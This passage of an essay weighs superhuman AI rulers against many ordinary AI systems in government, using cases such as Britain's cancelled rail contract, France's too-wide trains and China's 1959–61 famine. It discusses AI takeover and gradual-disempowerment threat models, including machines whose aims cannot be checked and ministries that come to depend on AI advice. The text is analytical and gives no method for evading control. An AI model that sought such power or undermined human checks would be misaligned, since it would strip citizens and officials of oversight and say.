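Distrust is another obstacle, because employers may prefer a slightly worse human to a machine whose aims they can't check, particularly for work where betrayal would do serious harm. Grace also thinks we should compare machines with people who have good AI tools, because those people may be nearly as capable. If they are, there would be less pressure to let machines act alone, though probably not for decisions that have to be made faster than a person can read.

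Grace's comparison with companies is less reassuring. She notes that large companies pursue their own goals and can do far more than any individual, so the usual argument for fearing AI seems to imply that they should have destroyed us already. One answer is that companies consist of people, who can leave, report crimes or refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues fear AI because it would remove the need for those people. Grace concludes that disaster from AI is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

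### Which failures would better reasoning prevent?

A machine that gained power might still govern badly. How much its intelligence would help depends on why governments fail. These four failures had different main causes:

| Failure | Main cause | What better reasoning could have done |
|---|---|---|
| In 2012 Britain cancelled the award of a major rail contract because officials had made mistakes in their calculations | Too little reasoning | Found the mistakes before the award |
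| In 2014 France's railways found that about 2,000 new trains were too wide for some 1,300 older platforms, because the planners had used measurements of newer ones | Missing local knowledge | Noticed the gap, though someone still had to measure the platforms |
| For years, European ministers set limits on fishing above the levels scientists recommended | Conflicting interests | Suggested a better bargain, though each minister still had a fishing industry to protect |
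| In 1990 Britain extended a flat-rate local tax, the "poll tax", to England and Wales, and millions of people did not pay | Lack of consent | Predicted the revolt, but not made people think the tax was fair |

A superhuman reasoner would help most with mistakes like those in the rail contract, and less with Fukuyama's water system, where engineers already know what to build but people disagree about who should pay. Hayek's point about local knowledge and Estlund's about consent apply to the other two kinds of failure.

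Most failures have more than one cause, so it would be hard to count how many are due to each. During China's famine of 1959 to 1961, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests because they feared punishment, and the state then took grain that villages needed to survive. A cleverer planner who believed the same reports would have made the same mistake. A machine with satellite pictures of the fields might have detected the exaggeration, but it could have saved people only if the government had been willing to act on its findings.

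Consent also matters in practice because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, governments rely on most people to obey the law and pay their taxes voluntarily. A government that used AI to watch and control everyone could manage with less consent. The researchers think such a government might have less crime, less corruption and better services, but give its citizens almost no say in what it did. Whether it governed well would depend on how much people value having a say.

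### Many ordinary systems instead of one ruler

Governments could get much of the benefit of better reasoning without a superhuman ruler. France could have avoided its platform problem by calling the stations and asking staff to measure the platforms. At ten minutes a call, checking 1,300 platforms would take about 217 hours, which twenty copies of an ordinary AI system could finish in about 11 hours. Another system could recalculate every figure in a rail contract before the minister signed it, and neither job would take more ability than a careful clerk has.

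Ordinary systems could also help where interests conflict. Suppose two countries would each reduce their armies if they could be sure the other was doing the same. AI systems could check this using satellite pictures and spending records, and both governments could appoint people to confirm the findings. A superhuman negotiator might find a better agreement, but the governments could still decide whether to accept it. Only a ruler could force the agreement on them, and that would take power more than intelligence.

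Some problems may be too complicated to divide into small jobs. A thousand systems that each improved one part of a health service might overlook a better design for the whole, or make conflicting changes. A single, more capable system might do better. But it could propose its redesign to a parliament, as expert commissions do now, without having the authority to impose it.

Using many ordinary AI systems is not automatically safe, because people could also hand power to them gradually. A ministry might start by using AI to check its calculations and eventually have no staff who could do them. It could guard against this by keeping enough trained staff to take over, and by occasionally switching the systems off for a week to test whether it could still pay pensions. If it couldn't, the minister would find it very hard to reject the systems' advice, even if none of them was cleverer than she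 was.
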